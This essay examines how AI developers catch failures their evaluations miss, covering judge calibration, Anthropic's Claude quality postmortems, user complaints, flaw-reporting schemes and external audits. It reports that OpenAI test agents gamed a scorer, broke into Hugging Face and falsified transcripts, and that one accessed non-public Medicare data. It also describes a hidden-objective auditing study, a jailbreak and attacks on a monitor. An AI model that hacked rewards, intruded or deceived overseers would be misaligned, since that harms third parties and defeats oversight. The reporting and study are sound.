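Developers usually summarise a calibration sample by the share of cases on which the automated judge and people agree. Label Studio, a maker of annotation software, describes how Netflix checked an automated judge of programme synopses against 100 to 200 examples marked by experts. The judge agreed with expert writers more than 85% of the time.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed check in *LongDS-Bench*. Their benchmark contains 68 data-analysis tasks with 2,225 requests, and a model judge compares each answer with a reference answer. A blind human audit covered 450 of the judge's marks, roughly half passes and half fails. The human and the judge agreed on 419, or 93.1%. In the other 31 cases, the judge had passed 22 wrong answers and failed nine right ones.

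About one in ten of the judge's passes and one in 25 of its fails were wrong. Within the sample, its catch rate was roughly 91%, which is good for a task where the judge is given the right answer. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was also one of the five models the benchmark tested. It came last, so any leniency towards its own answers did not lift it above the others.

Balancing the sample was sensible, because even a useless judge can have high overall agreement when failures are rare. A judge that passes everything the refund assistant says about deadlines would catch none of its deadline errors. But the assistant is right in 90% of refund conversations, so this judge would agree with a perfect human reader on 90% of them. If the deadline is the only fault, they would agree on 99.5% of all 100,000 conversations.

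Researchers often report Cohen's kappa to allow for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each marker passes things:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. Xu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86, which is strong agreement.

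Kappa does not show which way the errors fall, however. The judge in the earlier example catches 60% of wrong deadlines and passes 98% of correct ones. In refund conversations it would agree with a perfect reader

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 94.2%

of the time. That is slightly better than the agreement in LongDS-Bench, from a judge that misses four wrong deadlines in ten. Its kappa would be about 0.64, which many people would accept. A developer who wants to know about missed failures has to ask for the catch rate itself, and the calibration sample must contain enough failures to measure it. The same error rates also allow a statistical correction of the headline score.

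Even a measured catch rate covers only the failures that the human markers recognised. If a member of staff has forgotten the gift rule and the judge also fails to apply it, both will pass the wrong date, and the comparison will count this as agreement.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that an automated review missed and a person recognised. The paper's system, Brain Researcher, has AI agents analyse brain scans under rules set by a scientist, and includes an automated review of the conclusions. One hypothesis was that people with and without schizophrenia differ more in the connections between groups of brain regions than in those within them. After a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the analysis. It counted every statistically significant difference as support, including those in the opposite direction.

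Almost all the comparisons appeared to support the hypothesis, but this was due to a mistake that the automated review missed. A human reviewer found it by inspecting the code and the results. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis, and whether a comparison did so depended entirely on how the analysis measured connectivity.

Chen and colleagues then added an automatic check that the scoring rule matches the direction of the hypothesis, and a warning when a general-purpose agent takes over. Supporters of automation can fairly point out that software will now check for this error every time. But a person had to notice it first, and a high agreement rate on other cases would not have predicted the miss.

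### Letting software look for the failures

The most ambitious tools also try to spot the failures. They read transcripts, propose categories of failure and build the graders. *Do Automated Evals Work?*, a study by the consultancy Parlance Labs, compared automated results with human labels on 100 transcripts, according to hamel.dev.

In September 2026, Husain tried a newer tool, an Anthropic plugin, on conversations from an assistant for apartment renters (*Claude's new auto eval tool*). He was impressed that it found problems the other automated approaches had missed, including faults in formatting and in how the assistant passed callers to a human. He called it the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that searches for problems in one go.

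He still advised waiting before using the plugin. It proposed several possible failures and prompted him to choose one before he had looked at any conversations, so he could not tell whether the one it recommended was a real problem. It then showed him totals and prompted him to say whether he would have marked any case differently, which he could not do without seeing the cases. It also combined four checks on call transfers into a single pass-or-fail mark, although simple code could have handled three of them.

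Two of these faults concern the human check that the case for automation relies on. A person who approves totals without seeing the cases has not checked the judge. Husain told the plugin's author about the problems and expects changes. His review covers one trial on one product and gives no count of what the plugin found or missed, so it is better evidence that the tools are improving than of how good they are.

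*What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (Hamel's Blog, 2025) proposes that after a person has written the first notes, a model can suggest groups for them and apply the agreed categories to new cases. People should still do the first reading, review the groups, write the labels used to test a judge, and search for causes. Otherwise, a model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login problems, though they need different fixes.

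That advice dates from July 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. Husain and Shankar's own tools now automate more of the work. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool in which a person comments on transcripts while an agent updates the list of failures, checks earlier transcripts for each new one, and chooses what the person should read next. Husain and Shankar still object that other evaluation tools push people towards full automation before they have looked at their data (*Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, 2026).

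### Shared blind spots

The main objection to relying on automated review is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews. If the refund assistant wrongly applies the ordinary deadline to gifts, a judge built on a similar model may apply it too. Errors that models share can then go undetected no matter how many automated checks are run.

Supporters of this view reply that people have blind spots too. Twelve confirmed defects remained in ScienceAgentBench despite nine subject experts and several rounds of review. A model reading a refund policy for the first time might notice ambiguous wording that staff who have worked with the policy for years may no longer notice.

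I find this reply convincing against the idea that human review should be the only check, but it does not justify removing people.

The BenchGuard results suggest that models and human experts each miss some defects that the other finds. The models failed to match four of the 24 issues that experts had found in BIXBench, but they found defects in ScienceAgentBench that experts had overlooked.

How much a human check adds therefore depends on which cases people review. If the shop's staff read only the 390 conversations the judge flagged, they will remove its false alarms but miss the 200 wrong deadlines it passed. About one in 23 of the 4,610 refund conversations it did not flag has such an error.

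## The view that users and affected outsiders notice first

People who would rely mainly on user reports start from the fact that customers read all 200 of the wrong refund deadlines that the judge passes each week. Together, users see everything the system tells the public, and each has a reason to care whether what it tells them is right.

Users also put the system into situations that no test author imagined. Anthropic says users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A thousand such users would together spend 20,000 hours a week with the agent, working on their own code and with their own habits. They judge the result by whether they got what they needed, so they can notice faults that the marking instructions don't cover.

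Medicine relies on a similar arrangement. Regulators approve a drug after trials and then collect reports of suspected side effects, because nobody can establish a new drug's safety until it has been on the market for several years (Ribeiro-Vaz, Silva and colleagues, 2016, *How to promote adverse drug reaction reports using information systems*). But most side effects go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a British estimate that 10% or fewer reached the reporting system. In Canada, the national programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

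### Claude's worse replies in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's replies had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms that they had and traces the decline to three separate bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

From 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a much longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected far more than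 average.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the reply, or an obvious syntax error in code.

Engineers introduced the third bug on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates), when they rewrote the code that chooses each token and removed an old workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Without the workaround, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug behaved differently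 when engineers switched on debugging tools.

Some users complain every week, and a bug that affects less than 1% of one model's requests adds few complaints to the usual number. At first, Anthropic could not tell the reports from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August, after complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then the bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine change made that day.

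Anthropic normally checks its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers, and an early release to a small group. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely examine the faulty replies. User reports have an advantage over audits of ordinary traffic here, because a user who submits a bad conversation gives the engineers that evidence directly.

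Anthropic gives more precise dates for its fixes than for its diagnoses, so the time to each fix is an upper limit on the time to diagnosis. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began affecting users, but the fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September. It identified and reversed the stray-character bug after eight days. It reversed the third change for the small model Haiku 3.5 after nine or ten days. It did not reverse that change for Opus 3 until 12 September, more than two weeks after making it, when it noticed user reports that fitted the same bug.

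The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working set-up from a broken one. It also decided to run evaluations continuously on the servers that users reach, because a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect requests sent to the wrong server.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

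Half a year later, Claude Code users began complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three causes, all in the product built around the models.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting for how long the model thinks from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It did so knowing from internal tests that, on most tasks, the medium setting gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company restored it to high. The tests had measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic learned from its users that they considered it a bad trade.

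The second change, on 26 March, was a bug. When someone returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices as it worked. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also used up their allowances unusually fast, which Anthropic believes the bug also caused.

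Several people and an automated reviewer had checked the code for this change without spotting the bug. Anthropic's automated tests, of single components and of the whole program, had not caught it either, and nor had staff who used Claude Code in their daily work. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version meant for the public. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the bug first reached users.

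Anthropic called these idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. An evaluation suite based on the developer's idea of normal use would not have covered most of his use.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. With Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug, but with Opus 4.6 it did not. This supports the case for automated review. However, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the faulty change, and by the second review its engineers knew there was a bug to find.

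The third change shipped with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. To make the model less wordy, Anthropic instructed it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Users' complaints led engineers to remove lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and to run a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

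Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March. It again had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. At least one of the three faults affected users on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April.

Some users did their own analysis. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, examined 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing it straight away, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She also counted how often Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. These symptoms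 fit Anthropic's explanation well. However, Laurenzo dated the decline from around February, before the first of the three changes, and Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the standing instructions, and it will give its code reviewer more of the surrounding code. It will also wait before releasing changes that might make the model less capable, and then release them gradually. The company says users helped it find and fix the problems by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

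Both episodes are good evidence that users can notice faults that a well-equipped developer's tests miss. They do not show how often complaints are right, because companies rarely publish accounts of cases in which users said a model had got worse and engineers found nothing wrong.

### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

People can also be harmed by an AI system they have never used. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools. It had contained the attack and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

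The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the sequence from OpenAI's report. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders. It said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. METR later examined the agents' behaviour with another research group.

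Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. But OpenAI traced the attack to its agents after an alert from its own monitoring, so Hugging Face's warning may not have led OpenAI to the cause.

In the second incident, the affected outsider did not notice the breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public data in a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing past runs by its agents, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach and about four weeks after its security team had recorded it. It emailed a public address for security tip-offs, and staff at Services Australia, the agency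 responsible for Medicare, saw the message the following afternoon.

OpenAI says its agent accessed no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had relied on affected outsiders to report such intrusions, it might never have learned of this one.

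### Two and a half complaints a week

The refund assistant shows why early complaints are so easy to dismiss. Suppose that one affected customer in 200 complains. The 500 wrong deadlines a week then produce 2.5 complaints. The shop also receives about 40 complaints a week about other things, such as late parcels and broken kettles. If these arrive independently of one another, their weekly number typically varies by about the square root of the average:

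√40 ≈ 6.3.

A normal week might bring 34 complaints or 46. The fault raises the average from 40 to 42.5, which nobody would notice.

Waiting helps only slowly. Over n weeks, the fault adds 2.5n complaints, while the ordinary variation in the total is √(40n). The added complaints reach twice the ordinary variation when

2.5n = 2√(40n),

or after about 26 weeks. By then 13,000 customers would have received a wrong date. Even this assumes that the shop knows its normal average exactly and that nothing else changes for half a year.

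The shop can do much better by sorting complaints by subject. Suppose it receives an average of one complaint about refund deadlines every two weeks normally, and three a week with the fault. If the shop investigates whenever three or more arrive in the same week, it will have a false alarm about once every 70 weeks. It will have a 58% chance of catching the fault in the first week complaints arrive at the higher rate, and an 82% chance within two weeks.

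Someone could also read every complaint. At two minutes each, a week's complaints would take less than an hour and a half. About one in 17 would concern a wrong deadline, compared with one in 200 of all the assistant's conversations, so a reader would find far more of these errors in an hour of complaints than in an hour of randomly chosen conversations.

These results depend heavily on the assumed complaint rate. If one affected customer in ten complained, 50 extra complaints would arrive each week and the total would more than double. If only one in 2,000 did, the shop would receive one relevant complaint every four weeks, and even careful sorting might not distinguish it from the usual ones.

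### What users do not report

Customers can report only the errors they discover. If the assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle when she has 30, she will find out when the shop refuses her claim. If it tells her that she has 14 days, she may keep a kettle she could have returned and never learn of the mistake. Complaints would make the first error look common and the second rare, however often each actually occurs.

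Sometimes no one is watching the agent work. InfoQ quotes a Claude Code user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious when someone works with the agent directly, but can go unnoticed for several tasks in an automated sequence of jobs.

The people who report problems are not typical. In medicine, professionals are more likely to report severe or unexpected reactions than familiar ones, and media coverage can bring a surge of reports from patients. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* cites a study in which coverage of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, led to such a surge, and many of the extra reports were hard to confirm. A popular online thread about a model getting worse could easily cause a similar surge. Users may also like behaviour that harms them, as many seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

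Most importantly, user reports arrive after the harm. This may be tolerable for a wrong refund date, because the shop can apologise and honour the date it gave, but waiting for a report is a poor way to discover that an agent breaks into other organisations' computers.

Releasing changes gradually reduces the harm, but it also reduces the number of reports. If the shop gives a new version of the assistant to 5% of its customers, only 25 people a week will receive a wrong deadline. If one in 200 affected customers complains, the shop can expect to wait eight weeks for the first complaint. A small release is therefore unlikely to reveal an error that customers rarely report unless someone also reads the transcripts.

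### From a complaint to a test

A single complaint can still be useful if the developer turns it into a test. At the shop, staff would first find the conversation and check the date in it against the policy, since the customer may have misread the reply. They would then search other conversations for the same error, because the number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people received a wrong date. Finally, they would remove the customer's personal details and add her question and the correct deadline to the test suite.

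The engineer investigating a complaint should ask the assistant the same question many times. If the assistant makes the error in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, and the engineer may close the complaint as a misunderstanding. She needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the error at least once. A complaint like "The assistant is useless" gives her nothing to test, so she also needs enough detail to repeat the situation, which a copy of the conversation may provide.

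### Reporting flaws in general-purpose AI

Someone who finds a fault in a general-purpose model may not know whom to tell, and the same fault may affect several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, from developers, security organisations and public databases. Longpre and other researchers had already argued in a 2025 paper that such reporting was neither simple nor compatible between organisations.

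The survey found that even experienced researchers often did not know where to send a report. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but most asked for no detail about the model beyond its name. Developers also need to know the model's version and whether the person reached it through a website, another company's product or directly from their own software. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same fault. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a researcher who wants to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

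Their proposed remedy, FLARE-AI, is a free online form for reporting any flaw, whether or not it concerns security or has already hurt anyone. It was developed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, it shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30. The person can then download the report or choose which developers, security bodies and databases should receive it.

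*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar system in which organisations subscribe to the subjects that concern them. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with the name of one of its Llama models. The paper also calls for safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for people who test systems in good faith. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard version of this promise for AI developers to adopt.

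These schemes are too new for anyone to know whether they lead to more repairs. When FLARE-AI opened as a demonstration in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Its creators have yet to measure whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up responses. It also serves researchers better than ordinary users, who may not know that what they saw was a flaw.

The Medicare breach showed that developers also need to report to the people affected. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to establish more facts, and that it now thinks it better to share even partial information. Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome it. But companies can report only the incidents they have found, and OpenAI found this one two months late, in its own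 records.

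## The view that auditors from outside the company are needed

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records and decided when to tell the Australian government. Until then, the public had no way to learn of it. People who call for external audits want to change this. At present, a company usually chooses its own tests, marks them and decides which results to publish.

A company's own reviewers may miss things because they share its assumptions. If everyone at the shop has forgotten the gift rule, an outsider is more likely to look it up. The company's reviewers also work for a business that wants to release its product. OpenAI, for example, launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

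The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how little outsiders may be able to confirm. UK AISI tested the model's safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The fix may well have worked. Transformer objects that the public had to take OpenAI's word for this, and that OpenAI had no obligation to act on what UK AISI found.

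### Testing the system, the evaluations or the procedures

An external auditor can test the AI system, check the company's evaluations of it, or check whether the company follows its own procedures. These jobs differ greatly in how likely they are to reveal a failure that the company missed.

OpenAI describes independent testing of its models as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. An outsider testing the refund assistant could write her own questions based on the shop's policy, including some about gifts. She could then find the wrong deadline even if no task in the shop's suite would trigger it.

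An auditor who checks the evaluations asks how the company tested its system and whether the results support its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this a confirmatory assessment. Its value depends on how much of the underlying evidence the auditor examines. If she marks a sample of refund conversations herself, without seeing the judge's marks, she can find wrong dates that the judge passed. She will probably find nothing if she reads only a summary in which the judge and the staff agree 94% of the time.

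A confirmatory assessment can also show that a conclusion rests on weak evidence, without showing that the conclusion is wrong. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its autonomy tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the argument therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

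An auditor who checks only procedures might confirm that the shop's staff read 20 transcripts every week and filed their notes. If the staff don't know the gift rule, they could do all this and still miss the wrong date in the transcripts, and her audit wouldn't catch it. But she might discover why known faults go unfixed. At the company with the coffee-ordering agent, she could have noticed that the model judge's notes didn't reach anyone who could block a release.

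In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour and found new weaknesses in it.

### What access changes

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on access. The researchers gave a language model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to please reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, even where their scoring is faulty. The researchers had the language model read invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general aim.

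None of the teams knew the model's aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret.

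Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, and the fourth team may have differed from the others in ways besides access. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the researchers had left explicit descriptions of the reward models' mistakes in the training data. An auditor of a commercial model has neither advantage. Still, the experiment suggests that failing to find a problem through a chat window is not good evidence that nothing is wrong.

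A simpler fault can also escape an auditor who has only a chat window. Suppose that one in 50 refund questions concerns a gift and that the assistant gets the deadline wrong only for gifts. An auditor who asks 50 typical refund questions has a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

of never asking about a gift. If she can search the shop's transcripts for the word "gift", she can read as many such conversations as she likes. If she can see the judge's instructions, she may notice that the gift rule is missing before she has read any conversations.

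When auditors get access also matters. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while a company is still using it internally. It also argues that many risks depend on the controls around a model, which an evaluator cannot see by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work itself, but the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during OpenAI's own testing, is a strong example of damage before release.

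Evaluators often have very little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

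### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that negotiations were difficult because both companies at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets.

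Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters reports that the team has six people. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Infobae, an Argentine news site, adds that Anthropic's employees may otherwise talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR's other staff are not involved in the work.

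Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than most evaluators get. SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares companies' outside testing, describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

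The ban on customer data protects users' privacy but limits what the team can find. Under the same rule, an auditor at the shop could read the test transcripts and the judge's instructions, but not the conversations in which real customers get the wrong date.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Transluce, the research organisation that makes the transcript-search tool Docent, has the task most relevant to missed failures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will examine the evaluations OpenAI uses after training to check whether a model follows human intentions, and look for what is missing or could be better. Even if OpenAI had perfect scores on all these evaluations, Transluce might find that OpenAI has no test for some important failure.

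Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims they will test: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

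METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The search includes failures that OpenAI's tests and monitoring may have missed, and METR chooses what to investigate within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

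Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher. OpenAI can select which employees Apollo interviews and must approve in advance the models, documents and researchers that Transluce may use. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these restrictions are in the companies' own announcements.

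On 5 November, METR published findings from a separate project at Anthropic. It interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One of Anthropic's founders said that many of the conclusions matched his own. METR's findings are useful information from inside a secretive company, but they do not show whether outside evaluators find faults that the company's tests missed.

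### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives a better idea of what outsiders can find. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

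The investigation covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, including what the agents did, how they worked together and whether they tried to hide their actions. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies would work. In July, METR had said that a thorough investigation should trace the causes and test the remedies, and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

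OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used a shared message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the total was about 1,300. The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

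To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any external auditor can use this method to check whether a company has handed over everything, if she has a second record to compare it with.

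OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had accidentally received impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

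Anyone who reviews an agent's transcript may be reading a false record. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they experimented with falsifying them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries in which an agent had disguised the command it was running. All the cases the researchers found were small and easy to spot. They saw no sign of successful large-scale tampering, but they could not rule it out.

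The investigation also had the weaknesses of automated review. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues fear that this made some of the behaviour of the agents under review look more innocent than it was.

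OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private report had quoted more than 100. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task.

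### What the law requires

A company can currently decide how much outsiders see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators will remain in a weak position until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, but the accord is voluntary. A company could probably keep the promise by having someone check its procedures, without letting anyone regrade any transcripts.

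California's governor has signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, a non-profit group, came up with the idea of such organisations and proposed that the government license them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria (CNBC, 2026). Under Fathom's plan, auditors would examine what a system does as well as the company's paperwork. A registry helps a company or regulator find an auditor, but it does not by itself require anyone to re-examine a result.

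Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. How many missed failures these audits reveal will depend on what auditors have to examine. If they only have to confirm that a developer followed its own safety plan, they can approve the developer despite a failure that its plan never mentions.

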